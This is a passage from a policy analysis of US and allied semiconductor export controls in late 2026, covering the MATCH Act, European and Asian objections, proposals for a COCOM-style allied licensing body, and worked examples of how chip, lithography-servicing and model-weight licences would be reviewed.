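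The version in the defence bill is milder than the original. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The April drafts therefore show how the act was designed, but their deadlines and equipment lists may differ from those Congress finally votes on. As of 8 December 2026 the House had not voted, though it could do so that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the President's signature.

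A scandal about chips added momentum to the measures. Lawmakers had been examining China's access to Nvidia's products because of the company's alleged connections with a former executive of another firm, Megaspeed. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had shared no sensitive information. The bill would also restrict equipment sales by ASML and the Japanese toolmakers, which had no part in the affair.

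### Who would decide on chip licences

The AI Overwatch Act would take some decisions on AI chips away from the administration. According to Faisal, it would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Under the House sponsors' original version of the act, Congress could block a chip sale by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales.

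While a ban in law lasted, the administration could no longer offer China Blackwell licences in exchange for rare earths, although it could still approve the H200. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* makes a similar point about the MATCH Act, which would write equipment controls and the names of five Chinese companies into law instead of leaving them to the Commerce Department. Limiting the use of chip controls in trade talks matters to some of the Act's sponsors. When Trump met Xi again in September 2026, Schumer and Kim joined Senator Elizabeth Warren at a news conference about the meeting, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Democrats as pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi.

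Allies might welcome an American policy that the President cannot easily trade away, because matching it would be less risky. But the AI Overwatch Act would give the new power to Congress, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still be unable to veto a chip sale.

The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips to catch smuggling, a response to the long-standing weakness of end-use promises. Because the duty would fall on companies, allied governments would not have to pass matching laws. They would still be affected, because many of the tracked chips would be in data centres on their territory.

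According to McGuire, the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. If the rule applied to foreign data centres, an operator in Japan might need American permission to serve a Chinese customer even though no chip crossed a border.

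### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to end differences between American and allied controls. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says that Chinese companies can use subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers. It adds that they can buy from companies in allied countries the tools and servicing that American companies may not sell them.

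The sponsors have good reason to think that negotiation alone has not solved the second problem. Japanese and Dutch controls are still narrower than American ones, so American toolmakers lose orders while China can buy similar tools elsewhere. ChinaTalk describes the bill as the end of the allies' grace period for following American rules.

The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), one of the supporters' papers, misdescribes the gap in American controls. It argues that they do not stop allies from buying American chipmaking technology and reselling it to China, but American re-export rules already cover such resales. The sponsors' stronger argument concerns machines that allied companies make themselves.

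Outside Congress, the conservative group American Compass joined Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation in urging House leaders to keep strong chip provisions in the final defence bill. They wrote that China was exploiting the remaining gaps.

The case for a deadline also depends on how much harm the machines do and how soon China could replace them. The April bill tries to account for replacement by covering equipment that China cannot yet make at comparable quality and volume. If a Chinese company catches up with ASML in some type of machine, there is less reason to make ASML give up the sale. But the bill also covers some categories automatically, whether or not a Chinese equivalent exists, which weakens this safeguard.

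### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government has opposed the act mainly because it would apply American law to Dutch exports. The government had been lobbying against the act since at least June. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

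Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, took the same position in parliament on 26 November. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," he said, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His immediate aim was to get the act removed from the defence bill, because he thought its inclusion there made the act much more likely to pass. The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions.

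The Dutch had yielded to American pressure before, but they did so by adopting their own lithography controls, which did not single out China. Under the MATCH Act, the Dutch government would be acting under a public deadline set by Washington, and the controls would target China by name.

Sjoerdsma took the matter to the EU's trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to emphasise disputes among Western governments, but its account relies on the news site POLITICO and quotes the ministers directly. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

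After the meeting Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He offered closer coordination with the United States on an equal footing. He also said that European controls were effective and there was no leakage.

This last claim does not really answer the American complaint. Šefčovič may be right if leakage means that companies are breaking European rules, but the bill's sponsors object chiefly to sales that those rules allow. A Dutch company that legally services an older machine in a Chinese factory has not leaked anything by that definition, yet an American competitor might not be allowed to do the same work. The two sides disagree about how strict the controls should be, and better enforcement of the existing Dutch rules would not settle that.

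The EU has offered talks and wants an agreement between equals, but the governments have been negotiating about chipmaking equipment since at least 2018 without producing equal controls. The Americans can reasonably doubt that more talks will produce them without a deadline. The Europeans can answer that an agreement reached under threat of American jurisdiction would hardly be one between equals.

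### The toolmakers and East Asian suppliers

ASML has the most to lose. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to POLITICO figures that Stanciuc cites, while IO+ puts the Chinese share at about a fifth. The two figures may cover different periods. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The loss would probably be smaller, because the April bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China and Congress has since softened the text.

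ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. This is plausible, since Chinese toolmakers would gain customers that ASML could no longer supply. But China has been trying to replace foreign equipment for years, so the MATCH Act would strengthen an existing incentive. If Chinese companies cannot match ASML for another decade even with the extra demand, the restriction could still delay Chinese chipmaking considerably. ASML also has a commercial interest in Dassen's argument.

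German companies would feel the effects through ASML. Zeiss supplies its optics and Trumpf its lasers, which helps explain why Germany backed the Dutch. Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt supply chains.

Japan's main toolmakers face similar restrictions. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon with ASML as the bill's primary targets, and IO+ adds Tokyo Electron. Japan's interests differ slightly from the Netherlands' because its lithography companies compete with ASML. If Japan matched the American controls, it would want to be sure the Dutch did too. The April House bill addresses this by applying American controls to any supplier that holds out.

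South Korea has reasons both to dislike the bill and to accept it. It makes some chipmaking equipment, so it could count as an allied supplier country and have to adopt the controls. But Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, and the April bill's ban on covered equipment exempts existing factories there as long as they remain foreign-owned. The companies could keep equipping those factories as far as other rules allow, but the exemption would not cover new ones.

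### Whether Washington would enforce it

Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the act becomes law, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He also arranged to be in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

On paper, the April House bill would require officials to extend American controls if an ally has not complied, and would let them postpone this only once. The Battle Act did not limit waivers in this way, and the United States never cut off an ally's aid under it.

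The April bill leaves several ways to avoid a confrontation. An ally can comply by adopting policies that have "the same practical effect" as the American controls. American officials judge whether they do, so a sympathetic administration could accept a weaker Dutch rule as equivalent. The bill also sets no deadline for officials to issue the regulations that extend American controls to an ally. An American toolmaker could not easily sue to force officials to act, because the bill applies a section of export control law that puts such decisions largely beyond ordinary court review.

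The administration might have reasons to use this discretion to overlook a Dutch licence, since tighter equipment controls could upset an understanding with China. But the Dutch government would be taking a risk if it relied on American restraint, because the next administration could use the same discretion to restrict ASML. ASML would have to plan its Chinese business without knowing whether the United States would restrict it.

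## Proposals for a new allied control body, and the arguments over COCOM as a model

Since 2022 several writers have proposed a permanent body where allies would agree on common export controls, and they often cite COCOM as a precedent. Common controls would let ASML plan its Chinese business without guessing whether Washington would enforce an American law. None of the four main proposals asks for joint licence review, the COCOM procedure that let each member block another's sale.

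### Four proposals, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, soon after the allies had restricted exports to Russia, Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Weinstein, a Georgetown University researcher, called for a new export control regime. A core group of technologically advanced democracies would agree on goods, buyers and uses to control for reasons that the existing regimes do not cover, such as China's economic strategy and human rights abuses. Members would harmonise their licensing policies so that they judged applications by similar standards, though each government would still decide the applications it received. In return, they would drop most licence requirements among themselves, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial controls. The proposal leaves open which countries would join, how they would vote, and which features of COCOM they should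 copy or avoid.

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written after the American chip rules of October 2022, proposes a coalition that would include chip producers outside Wassenaar, such as Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. Members would agree on common items to control, share information, consult regularly and give one another advance notice of exports.

Its main historical example comes from the 1990s, when China began a chipmaking programme called Project 909. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing American companies' licence applications. With advance notice, Washington could have objected in time, but it could not have stopped the sales. The arrangement would resemble the US-Japanese consultations on supercomputers more than COCOM.

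*COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari, 2024) takes the old committee's name but does not mention its veto. It proposes that governments consult one another before any of them issues export control rules. Countries that make no chipmaking equipment could join, because goods may pass through them on the way to China. Bhandari points to Singapore, where certain American chip firms' sales rose fivefold in a year, although a rise in sales does not prove diversion. Chip companies could attend as observers and warn governments about badly drafted rules, but they would also learn which products to sell before new rules took effect.

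The most recent proposal, published by Just Security in July 2026, is narrower. Under it, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would begin with controls on chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. The article criticises Wassenaar for leaving licences to each member's discretion. It proposes that members align their control lists and licensing policies, but does not propose that they examine applications together.

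According to the article, the legal basis for this body could come from the STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced alongside the MATCH Act in April. The STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to agree with allies on shared objectives, including for chemicals such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. The MATCH Act would serve as the threat against allies who refused to cooperate.

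| Proposal | Members | Scope | How members would coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Advanced democracies, not yet chosen | Goods, buyers and uses outside the existing regimes | Shared controls and similar licensing policies |
| CSIS | Allies and other chip producers | Advanced chips and chipmaking | Shared control items, advance notice and consultation |
| Bhandari | Allies and transit countries, with companies as observers | High-technology exports | Consultation on proposed rules |
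| Just Security | Six chip and equipment producers | Chipmaking equipment at first | Shared lists and similar licensing policies |

None of the four proposals specifies a voting rule, even for the control list. The Netherlands could on its own keep a lithography machine off the list if decisions had to be unanimous, but not if a majority were enough.

### International licensing of AI chips

COCOM restricted sales that might strengthen the Soviet bloc. Researchers on AI governance have instead proposed chip controls to prevent anyone, including member countries, from training dangerous AI models. Under these proposals, a rival could qualify to buy chips and an ally could be refused.

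*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to any country that has not met international safeguards. Supplier states would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively. China would probably start outside the agency but could regain access to chips by complying.

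The paper concedes that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions, and that refusals would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. It argues that existing American controls already create those incentives and give China no comparable way to regain access.

Other proposals differ in who would issue the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The council would set chip thresholds and control lists and classify buyers, but national agencies would still decide on licence applications, as they do under Wassenaar. The authors want governments to be able to pause the training of very powerful models, so they also propose limiting how many chips a buyer could purchase.

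*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) briefly suggests a shared list of countries subject to controls on AI chips and their main components. Exports to those countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. Scher and Thiergart warn that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

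The proposal closest to COCOM's joint review comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that names COCOM among its precedents. Members would give an international technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own territory, and could not proceed without its approval. The body would by default approve transfers among members and refuse all others.

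Chipmaking equipment would face a stricter test. An Executive Council would have to approve every transfer by consensus, weighing the risk that the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues' reason is that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can go on producing new ones, so a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and withdraw.

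The council's first members would be the United States and China, so two rivals would review licences jointly. Each could veto the export of Dutch machines to the other's factories. The Netherlands, the main equipment supplier, would have no vote unless the council admitted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

The draft treaty also covers chips after they are sold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to stay in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. COCOM relied in most cases on a buyer's signed promise, but a treaty between rivals could hardly do the same, and the inspections it needs would be far more intrusive than anything in the four allied proposals.

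### A common threat and American leverage

COCOM's members broadly agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that Europe's main security problem today is Russia, and that Europeans have reason to doubt that the United States would help them against it. After disparaging NATO for a year, the United States is poorly placed to ask NATO members for a favour over China. Wolf and Weinstein hoped to build on the response to Russia, but they also recognised that China would be harder because few cases for joint action are as clear as an invasion.

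Yet COCOM lasted for decades despite its members' doubts about restricting civilian technology. Lewis also says that Europeans regard China's trade policies as predatory and might control technology transfers for their own reasons. But those reasons may not lead them to the controls Washington wants. A government worried about subsidised Chinese imports may prefer tariffs on Chinese goods to a ban on selling lithography machines to China.

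In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was three and a half times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The United States no longer has that kind of leverage, but it can offer or withhold technology and access to its market. Under a trade agreement that Just Security describes, Taiwan gets better terms in the American market and must write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. Taiwan also relies on American weapons, so its consent is weak evidence of what the Netherlands would accept.

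The United States threatened other governments more openly in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its new chip rules could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. The rule also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American-owned companies there that meet reporting requirements.

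Such threats can make a government change its control list, but they are a poor basis for joint review. COCOM also reviewed American sales, so an equivalent committee today would give Japan and the Netherlands a vote on Nvidia's H200 sales to China. An ally that accepted an American veto over its exports would presumably want the same power over American exports.

### What the allies would lose in China

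Western Europe traded little with the Soviet bloc. Its imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totalled nearly $2.5 billion in 1955, or roughly $27 billion in 2022 prices, whereas South Korea alone sold $66 billion of chips to customers in China in 2022.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because economies have grown and the South Korean figure includes sales to foreign companies that assemble products in China. But individual industries do depend on China, which has recently accounted for about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales and a fifth or more of ASML's revenue. Bhandari accepts that some will consider a COCOM for China "far-fetched" because of the country's place in global supply chains.

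A narrow regime would affect only part of this trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share of the industry's revenue is much larger because each one is expensive, but controls on them can still leave most chip trade alone. Just Security has a wider aim, which includes stopping China from dominating the older kinds of chip used in cars and refrigerators. Controls on the equipment for making those chips would lose toolmakers many more orders.

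China can also retaliate. In 2025 it used controls on rare earths to get the United States to suspend a rule. In April 2026 it issued regulations that let it forbid companies operating in China from complying with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial. If the United States banned a Dutch sale under the foreign direct product rule, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. In November, after Washington announced its rules on remote access to chips, China promised further "necessary measures", according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

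Just Security argues that common controls would reduce this danger. If the Netherlands itself banned the sale, ASML would be obeying Dutch law, and China could not invoke its rules against American jurisdiction. But China could respond in other ways, and its ambassador earlier threatened the Netherlands over controls that the Dutch government was adopting itself.

A joint decision might spread the blame, as the COCOM list did when Japan used it to justify refusing exports to China. This works less well if only one country makes the product. China would know that only the Dutch government could license an extreme ultraviolet machine, whatever the committee decided. It could still put all its pressure on the Netherlands, unless the other members had agreed to share the cost.

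### Secrecy

COCOM's secrecy protected it from parliamentary debate. A new body would find it harder to avoid such debate because EU governments now publish their national control lists, ASML tells investors about restrictions on its machines, and Congress publicly debates what allies should do.

Some secrecy is still possible. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States have kept the terms of their January 2023 understanding confidential for almost four years. A committee could also discuss particular sales in private, because licence applications contain commercial secrets that governments do not normally publish. Governments would find it much harder to hide a promise to obey the committee, because Dutch lawmakers who object to American law governing Dutch exports would want to know whether the committee gave the United States a veto over them.

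### Few suppliers, fast-changing products

New producers in Asia weakened COCOM during its last decade. Lewis doubts that chips offer much of a chokepoint today, because many countries make them and China can build modern weapons with chips a decade behind the best. He is right that older chips are widely available, but his argument does not apply to the most advanced AI chips or to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which still depend on very few suppliers.

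This concentration would make a new agreement easier to enforce than COCOM's, but it also removes one reason for a committee, which is to restrain competing suppliers. With only one supplier, joint review mainly gives other governments a say over that supplier's exports.

COCOM was also slow. Its members argued about computers for ten years, while AI chips can become outdated within a few years or even months. This fast change can help controls, because a buyer's stockpile soon loses value and continued refusals hurt more. But a unanimity rule can delay adding new chips to the control list. Bhandari admits that a new committee might take a long time over major decisions, and that the targeted companies would probably stockpile in the meantime.

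Scher and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under their proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change certain limits on AI training and chip clusters immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any council member could veto it. An allied body could handle its control list in the same way. Members would restrict a new product first and then have 30 days to debate it, so sellers would no longer benefit from delay. A permanent listing would still need unanimity.

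Joint review is badly suited to remote access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists remote access among the problems that export controls do not solve by themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

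Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that governments could also verify who uses advanced AI systems through the cloud and restrict what those users may ask a model to do. It warns that separate national rules would leave gaps between jurisdictions, where evasion tends to occur. COCOM allowed 18 days for the first decision on a single machine, so a committee could not examine every cloud customer. Allies would need common rules for data-centre operators, and joint review could cover at most the chips installed in the data centres.

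### Paying allies for lost sales

The losses from chip controls fall unevenly. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset these losses if it wants allied cooperation to last. In 2023, some Japanese policymakers and executives feared that following Washington would provoke Beijing and harm companies with many Chinese customers. Park adds that mixed American signals, such as reported disagreements over the H20, make cooperation harder to sustain.

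The earlier example of two suppliers can show when compensation works. Suppose only country A can make the machine, and a sale earns it 2 but causes each country a security loss, L, of 1.5. A gains 0.5 by selling, and country B loses 1.5. If B paid A 1 not to sell, A would have 1 instead of 0.5, and B would lose 1 instead of 1.5. Any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves both better off. B does not have to replace the full 2 in lost sales, because A also avoids its own security loss of 1.5.

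If L is only 0.8, A gains 1.2 by selling, but B would pay at most 0.8 to prevent the sale, so no deal is possible. The sale also earns more than the total harm it does to the two countries. In this example, B can compensate A for not selling only if L is greater than 1.

Retaliation raises the compensation A needs for refusing. Let L be 1.5 again, and suppose the buyer's government would punish A's refusal by imposing a cost of 1.2 on A. A now needs at least 1.7, which is more than B alone would pay. Two partners that each stood to lose 1.5 could cover that amount together, which is an argument for sharing the cost through a group. But each partner would prefer the other to pay, and A has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

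Governments could compensate one another with market access instead of money. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) recommends that Seoul restrict technology with possible military uses. ITIF expects wider access to allied markets to gradually make up for lost exports to China. But a company can lose its Chinese orders as soon as a rule takes effect and may need years to replace them. Toolmakers might recover some sales sooner. Just Security notes that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese firms for ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. This would replace lost revenue only if those chipmakers want to buy more.

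Compensation must also last through a change of policy in Washington. If an ally gives up Chinese customers in exchange for trade terms that the next president withdraws, it may be unable to win those customers back. Regular payments or purchase commitments would be safer for the ally than a general promise of market access.

### The case for small informal groups

The allies could instead continue to form groups as problems arise. A standing body would have to choose one membership, even though different problems involve different suppliers. In 2018 the State Department convened a forum of 15 like-minded countries on sensitive technologies. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment needed only three governments, while 37 countries joined the American-led controls on Russia.

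Informal groups can also start sooner. Lewis notes that Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate. Wolf and Weinstein, who thought a new regime might take many years, recommended that allies meanwhile set standards for the legal powers and resources each national export control agency needs. The CSIS survey of allied law likewise treats enforcement capacity and willingness to act as requirements separate from legal authority.

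This work would be useful with or without a new body, because joint review cannot replace competent national ministries, as the Toshiba case showed.

Informal cooperation can fade, however, as Wolf and Weinstein warned when they asked allies to make their cooperation on Russia permanent. It also depends heavily on regular contact among officials, which the Commerce Department reportedly restricted in 2025. A formal body would at least give partners scheduled meetings where they could question American decisions, such as the change in policy on the H200, although without a veto they still could not have prevented that change.

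The choice also depends on how long the controls are meant to last. Wessner (2026), who had also helped write the CSIS proposal for a new regime, argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and should accompany sustained investment in innovation. If the aim is a delay of a few years, negotiations as long as Wassenaar's could use up much of that time. The allies could reduce this risk by keeping their existing controls in force during the talks, as COCOM's members did with their lists after the committee closed in 1994.

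## How chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights would fare under each arrangement

None of the four allied proposals follows a single sale from application to decision. The four applications below do. They are illustrations with fictional orders, but the surrounding rules are those of early December 2026. The group consists of the six chip and equipment producers that Just Security suggested for a new regime: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It could use any of three procedures:

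- Under consultation, the government that receives an application describes it to the other five, hears their views and decides alone.
- Under a no-undercut rule in its strict form, it may not approve a sale that a partner has already refused.
- Under joint review by unanimity, all six must agree before the sale can go ahead, as in COCOM.

### H200-class chips for a Chinese buyer

An American chip company wants to sell 2,000 H200-class chips to an internet company in Shanghai. It applies to BIS, which now judges such cases individually, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may also see the application. No foreign government takes part in the decision. In CSIS's 2026 survey, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, several exporters said that applications for China seem to wait at the last stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. A few senior officials can therefore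 stop a sale by not giving that guidance.

Under consultation, BIS would tell its partners who the buyer was and what it wanted the chips for. The Netherlands could ask why it should withhold chipmaking machines if China can buy finished chips from Nvidia. The Netherlands can already make this complaint, but consultation would let it do so before BIS decided on a particular sale, which BIS could still approve.

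A no-undercut rule would probably not apply to chip sales, because no partner is likely to have already refused the same sale. Even Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, may see only a shipment to America, because the chips go there first for testing.

Under joint review, all six governments would see the licence application and any of them could block the sale. South Korea and Taiwan earn money from the H200's memory and manufacture, so they have a commercial reason to agree. The Netherlands and Japan have less to gain from the sale and have already restricted their own companies' exports to China. Either might ask for something in return for agreeing, such as the protection against chip shortages that the January 2026 rule gives only to American customers. The President could no longer promise H200s to Xi on his own, unless the United States invoked a national interest exception.

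### Servicing an immersion lithography machine in China

A Chinese factory that bought an immersion lithography machine from ASML in 2023 might now need a replacement part, a software update and a week's work by an ASML engineer. ASML would apply to the Dutch authorities for any licences these required. The part and the update may each need a licence, but the engineer's visit may not, because allied laws cover services less fully than American law does. Where no licence is needed, the partners would have no application to review. They would therefore first have to agree that every member will require licences for servicing, and some members might need new laws to do so.

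Suppose they have done this. Under consultation, the Dutch government would describe the repair to its partners. American officials would probably argue against it, as they have argued against servicing in general since at least 2024, but the Dutch would decide. The main change from today would be that the partners regularly discuss individual servicing jobs.

A no-undercut rule would have little effect if it applied to each repair job separately. If Japan refused to let Nikon repair a Nikon machine, the Netherlands could still let ASML repair an ASML machine in the same factory. The group could apply the rule to whole factories, so that once one member refused to allow support for a factory, no other member could allow support for any machine there. An American refusal would then bind ASML. This is close to what the MATCH Act's sponsors want, except that a Dutch refusal would also bind American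 toolmakers.

Under joint review, the United States or Japan could block the repair or delay it by leaving the question open. If the machine cannot run without the part, a 32-day wait (the sum of COCOM's first two deadlines) would mean a month of lost output for the factory. Machines need repairs throughout their lives, so the group would probably have to approve yearly service contracts instead of single visits, and it would then know less about what each engineer did.

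### 10,000 AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia

An American server maker wants to send 10,000 H200-class chips to a Malaysian data-centre company, and BIS fears that the company will resell them to China. The sale needs a US licence under BIS's November rule. American departments see the application, and BIS can refuse it. The Malaysian government has no formal say.

Resale is a legitimate concern. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

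Consultation could be more useful here than in the first two cases because the partners may know something about the buyer. Taiwanese companies assemble many AI servers, and one of them might have refused to sell to the same customer. BIS would still make the decision, but it would have good reason to consider that information.

A no-undercut rule could block the sale. If the EU's new controls on advanced computing chips cover this type, Germany might already have refused to let a German distributor sell 500 of them to the same company. BIS would then have to refuse all 10,000. The buyer could still try again through a newly registered company.

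Under joint review, any of the six could block the sale, but Malaysia would have no vote. The group would first have to agree that it could review sales to friendly countries, since COCOM reviewed only sales to communist ones. It would also have to deal with the November rule's exemption for American-owned companies, because exempt orders would produce no application to review. Partners would probably not accept a committee that could block chips for a Malaysian company but not for its American-owned competitor in Malaysia.

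### A frontier model's weights for a cloud company in India

An American developer probably needs no licence today to give an Indian cloud company a copy of its best model's weights so that Indian customers can use the model on local computers. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on such weights, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control-list entry in November. BIS can still write to a particular company and require it to get a licence.

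If the United States restored the entry, the developer would apply to BIS. The partners would not need the weights to assess the case, because the file could describe what the model can do, how the Indian company would prevent theft and who would have access. Under consultation, the partners would comment and the United States would decide.

A no-undercut rule would need a new definition of "essentially identical". Two models with entirely different weights may be equally good at finding flaws in software, so the group would have to compare the models' results on agreed tests.

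Under joint review, any member could veto a transfer of model weights before delivery, which is especially valuable because nobody can reliably recall a file once someone has copied it. But the group could not stop Chinese developers from publishing their own weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, from July 2026. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Refusing the American weights in July would still have denied the buyer a more capable model, but that advantage shrinks as open models improve.

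All six governments would see the relevant parts of each file under consultation and joint review, but only notices of refusal under a no-undercut rule.

| Application | Who applies and who can stop it today | Consultation | No-undercut rule | Joint review by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips for China | US seller; US government | Partners comment, US decides | Unlikely to apply, since no partner has probably refused first | Any member can block the American sale |
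| Lithography servicing in China | ASML, if it needs a licence; Dutch government | Partners comment, the Dutch decide | Little effect unless the group defines it by factory | Any member can block or delay the repair |
| 10,000 AI chips for Malaysia | US seller; US government | Partners add information about the buyer, US decides | A partner's refusal of the same buyer binds the US | Any member can block; Malaysia has no vote |
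| Model weights for India | Probably nobody; US government, if it sends the developer a letter | Only if the US requires a licence; US decides | Needs a test of which models are equivalent | Only if the US requires a licence; any member can block |

### Joint review would bind the United States too

American officials have mostly wanted stricter controls from their partners, but joint review would also give those partners control over American sales. In its annual report, BIS criticises the Biden administration for granting over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. If the items had been on a common embargo list, Japan or the Netherlands could have objected to every one of those licences. BIS granted only 16 new licences of this kind in the last three quarters of 2025, so partners would now have far fewer to block. American policy on H200 sales,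 however, has become more permissive.

COCOM did not refuse any American requests in the mid-1970s, but a new committee might refuse some. The United States is now stricter than its partners about chipmaking equipment but is willing to sell China a powerful AI chip. If the United States blocked a Dutch repair of chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands could respond by blocking an Nvidia sale.

They could also agree to approve both, which might defeat the purpose of the controls. Suppose that the two countries no longer sell the same machine, as they did in the earlier example. Each is now the only seller of its own product, earns 2 from selling it, and loses L in security from each sale by either country. If both sell, each gets 2 − 2L. If L is 1.5, that is −1, and both would do better to use their vetoes. Swapping approvals leaves them better off only if L is below 1. But a government under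 pressure from its exporters may give the earnings of 2 more weight than the security loss, especially if the loss will come years later.

South Korea might use a veto to bargain over equipment for South Korean-owned factories in China. In September 2025 BIS revoked authorisations that had let South Korean and Taiwanese-owned factories there receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences. A veto would not let South Korea grant those licences itself, but South Korea could withhold its approval of H200 sales until BIS granted them.

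### The caseload

COCOM handled 1,087 requests in 1977, about 21 a week. BIS alone processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or 587 a week, which is 28 times as many.

A new committee would not have to examine every export licence, and COCOM never did. GAO's *Administration of U.S. Export Licensing Should Be Consolidated To Be More Responsive* (1978) reports that the Commerce Department issued 50,737 licences in 1977. The United States sent COCOM 419 requests that year, about one for every 121 licences. At the same rate, BIS would have sent a committee about 250 cases in 2025, or five a week.

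The number of cases depends mostly on how much the group chooses to review. If 5% of American applications qualified, the United States alone would submit 29 a week, more than all of COCOM's members together submitted per week in 1977. Other countries would add their own. Britain, which is not one of the six, made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. A committee that reviewed only advanced AI chips and a short list of machines looks manageable, but one that reviewed every dual-use item would not be.

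American officials would also have to study their partners' cases. In 1977 the other COCOM members submitted 668 requests. The same number today would add only about 2% to BIS's caseload, but most would be difficult, since governments would not send routine sales to the committee.

### How much delay joint review would add

BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. Most of the slowdown came before the change of government, as the average had already reached 60 days in 2024 by BIS's own figures. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), which compares the 2023 and 2025 averages, blames the present administration for long delays.

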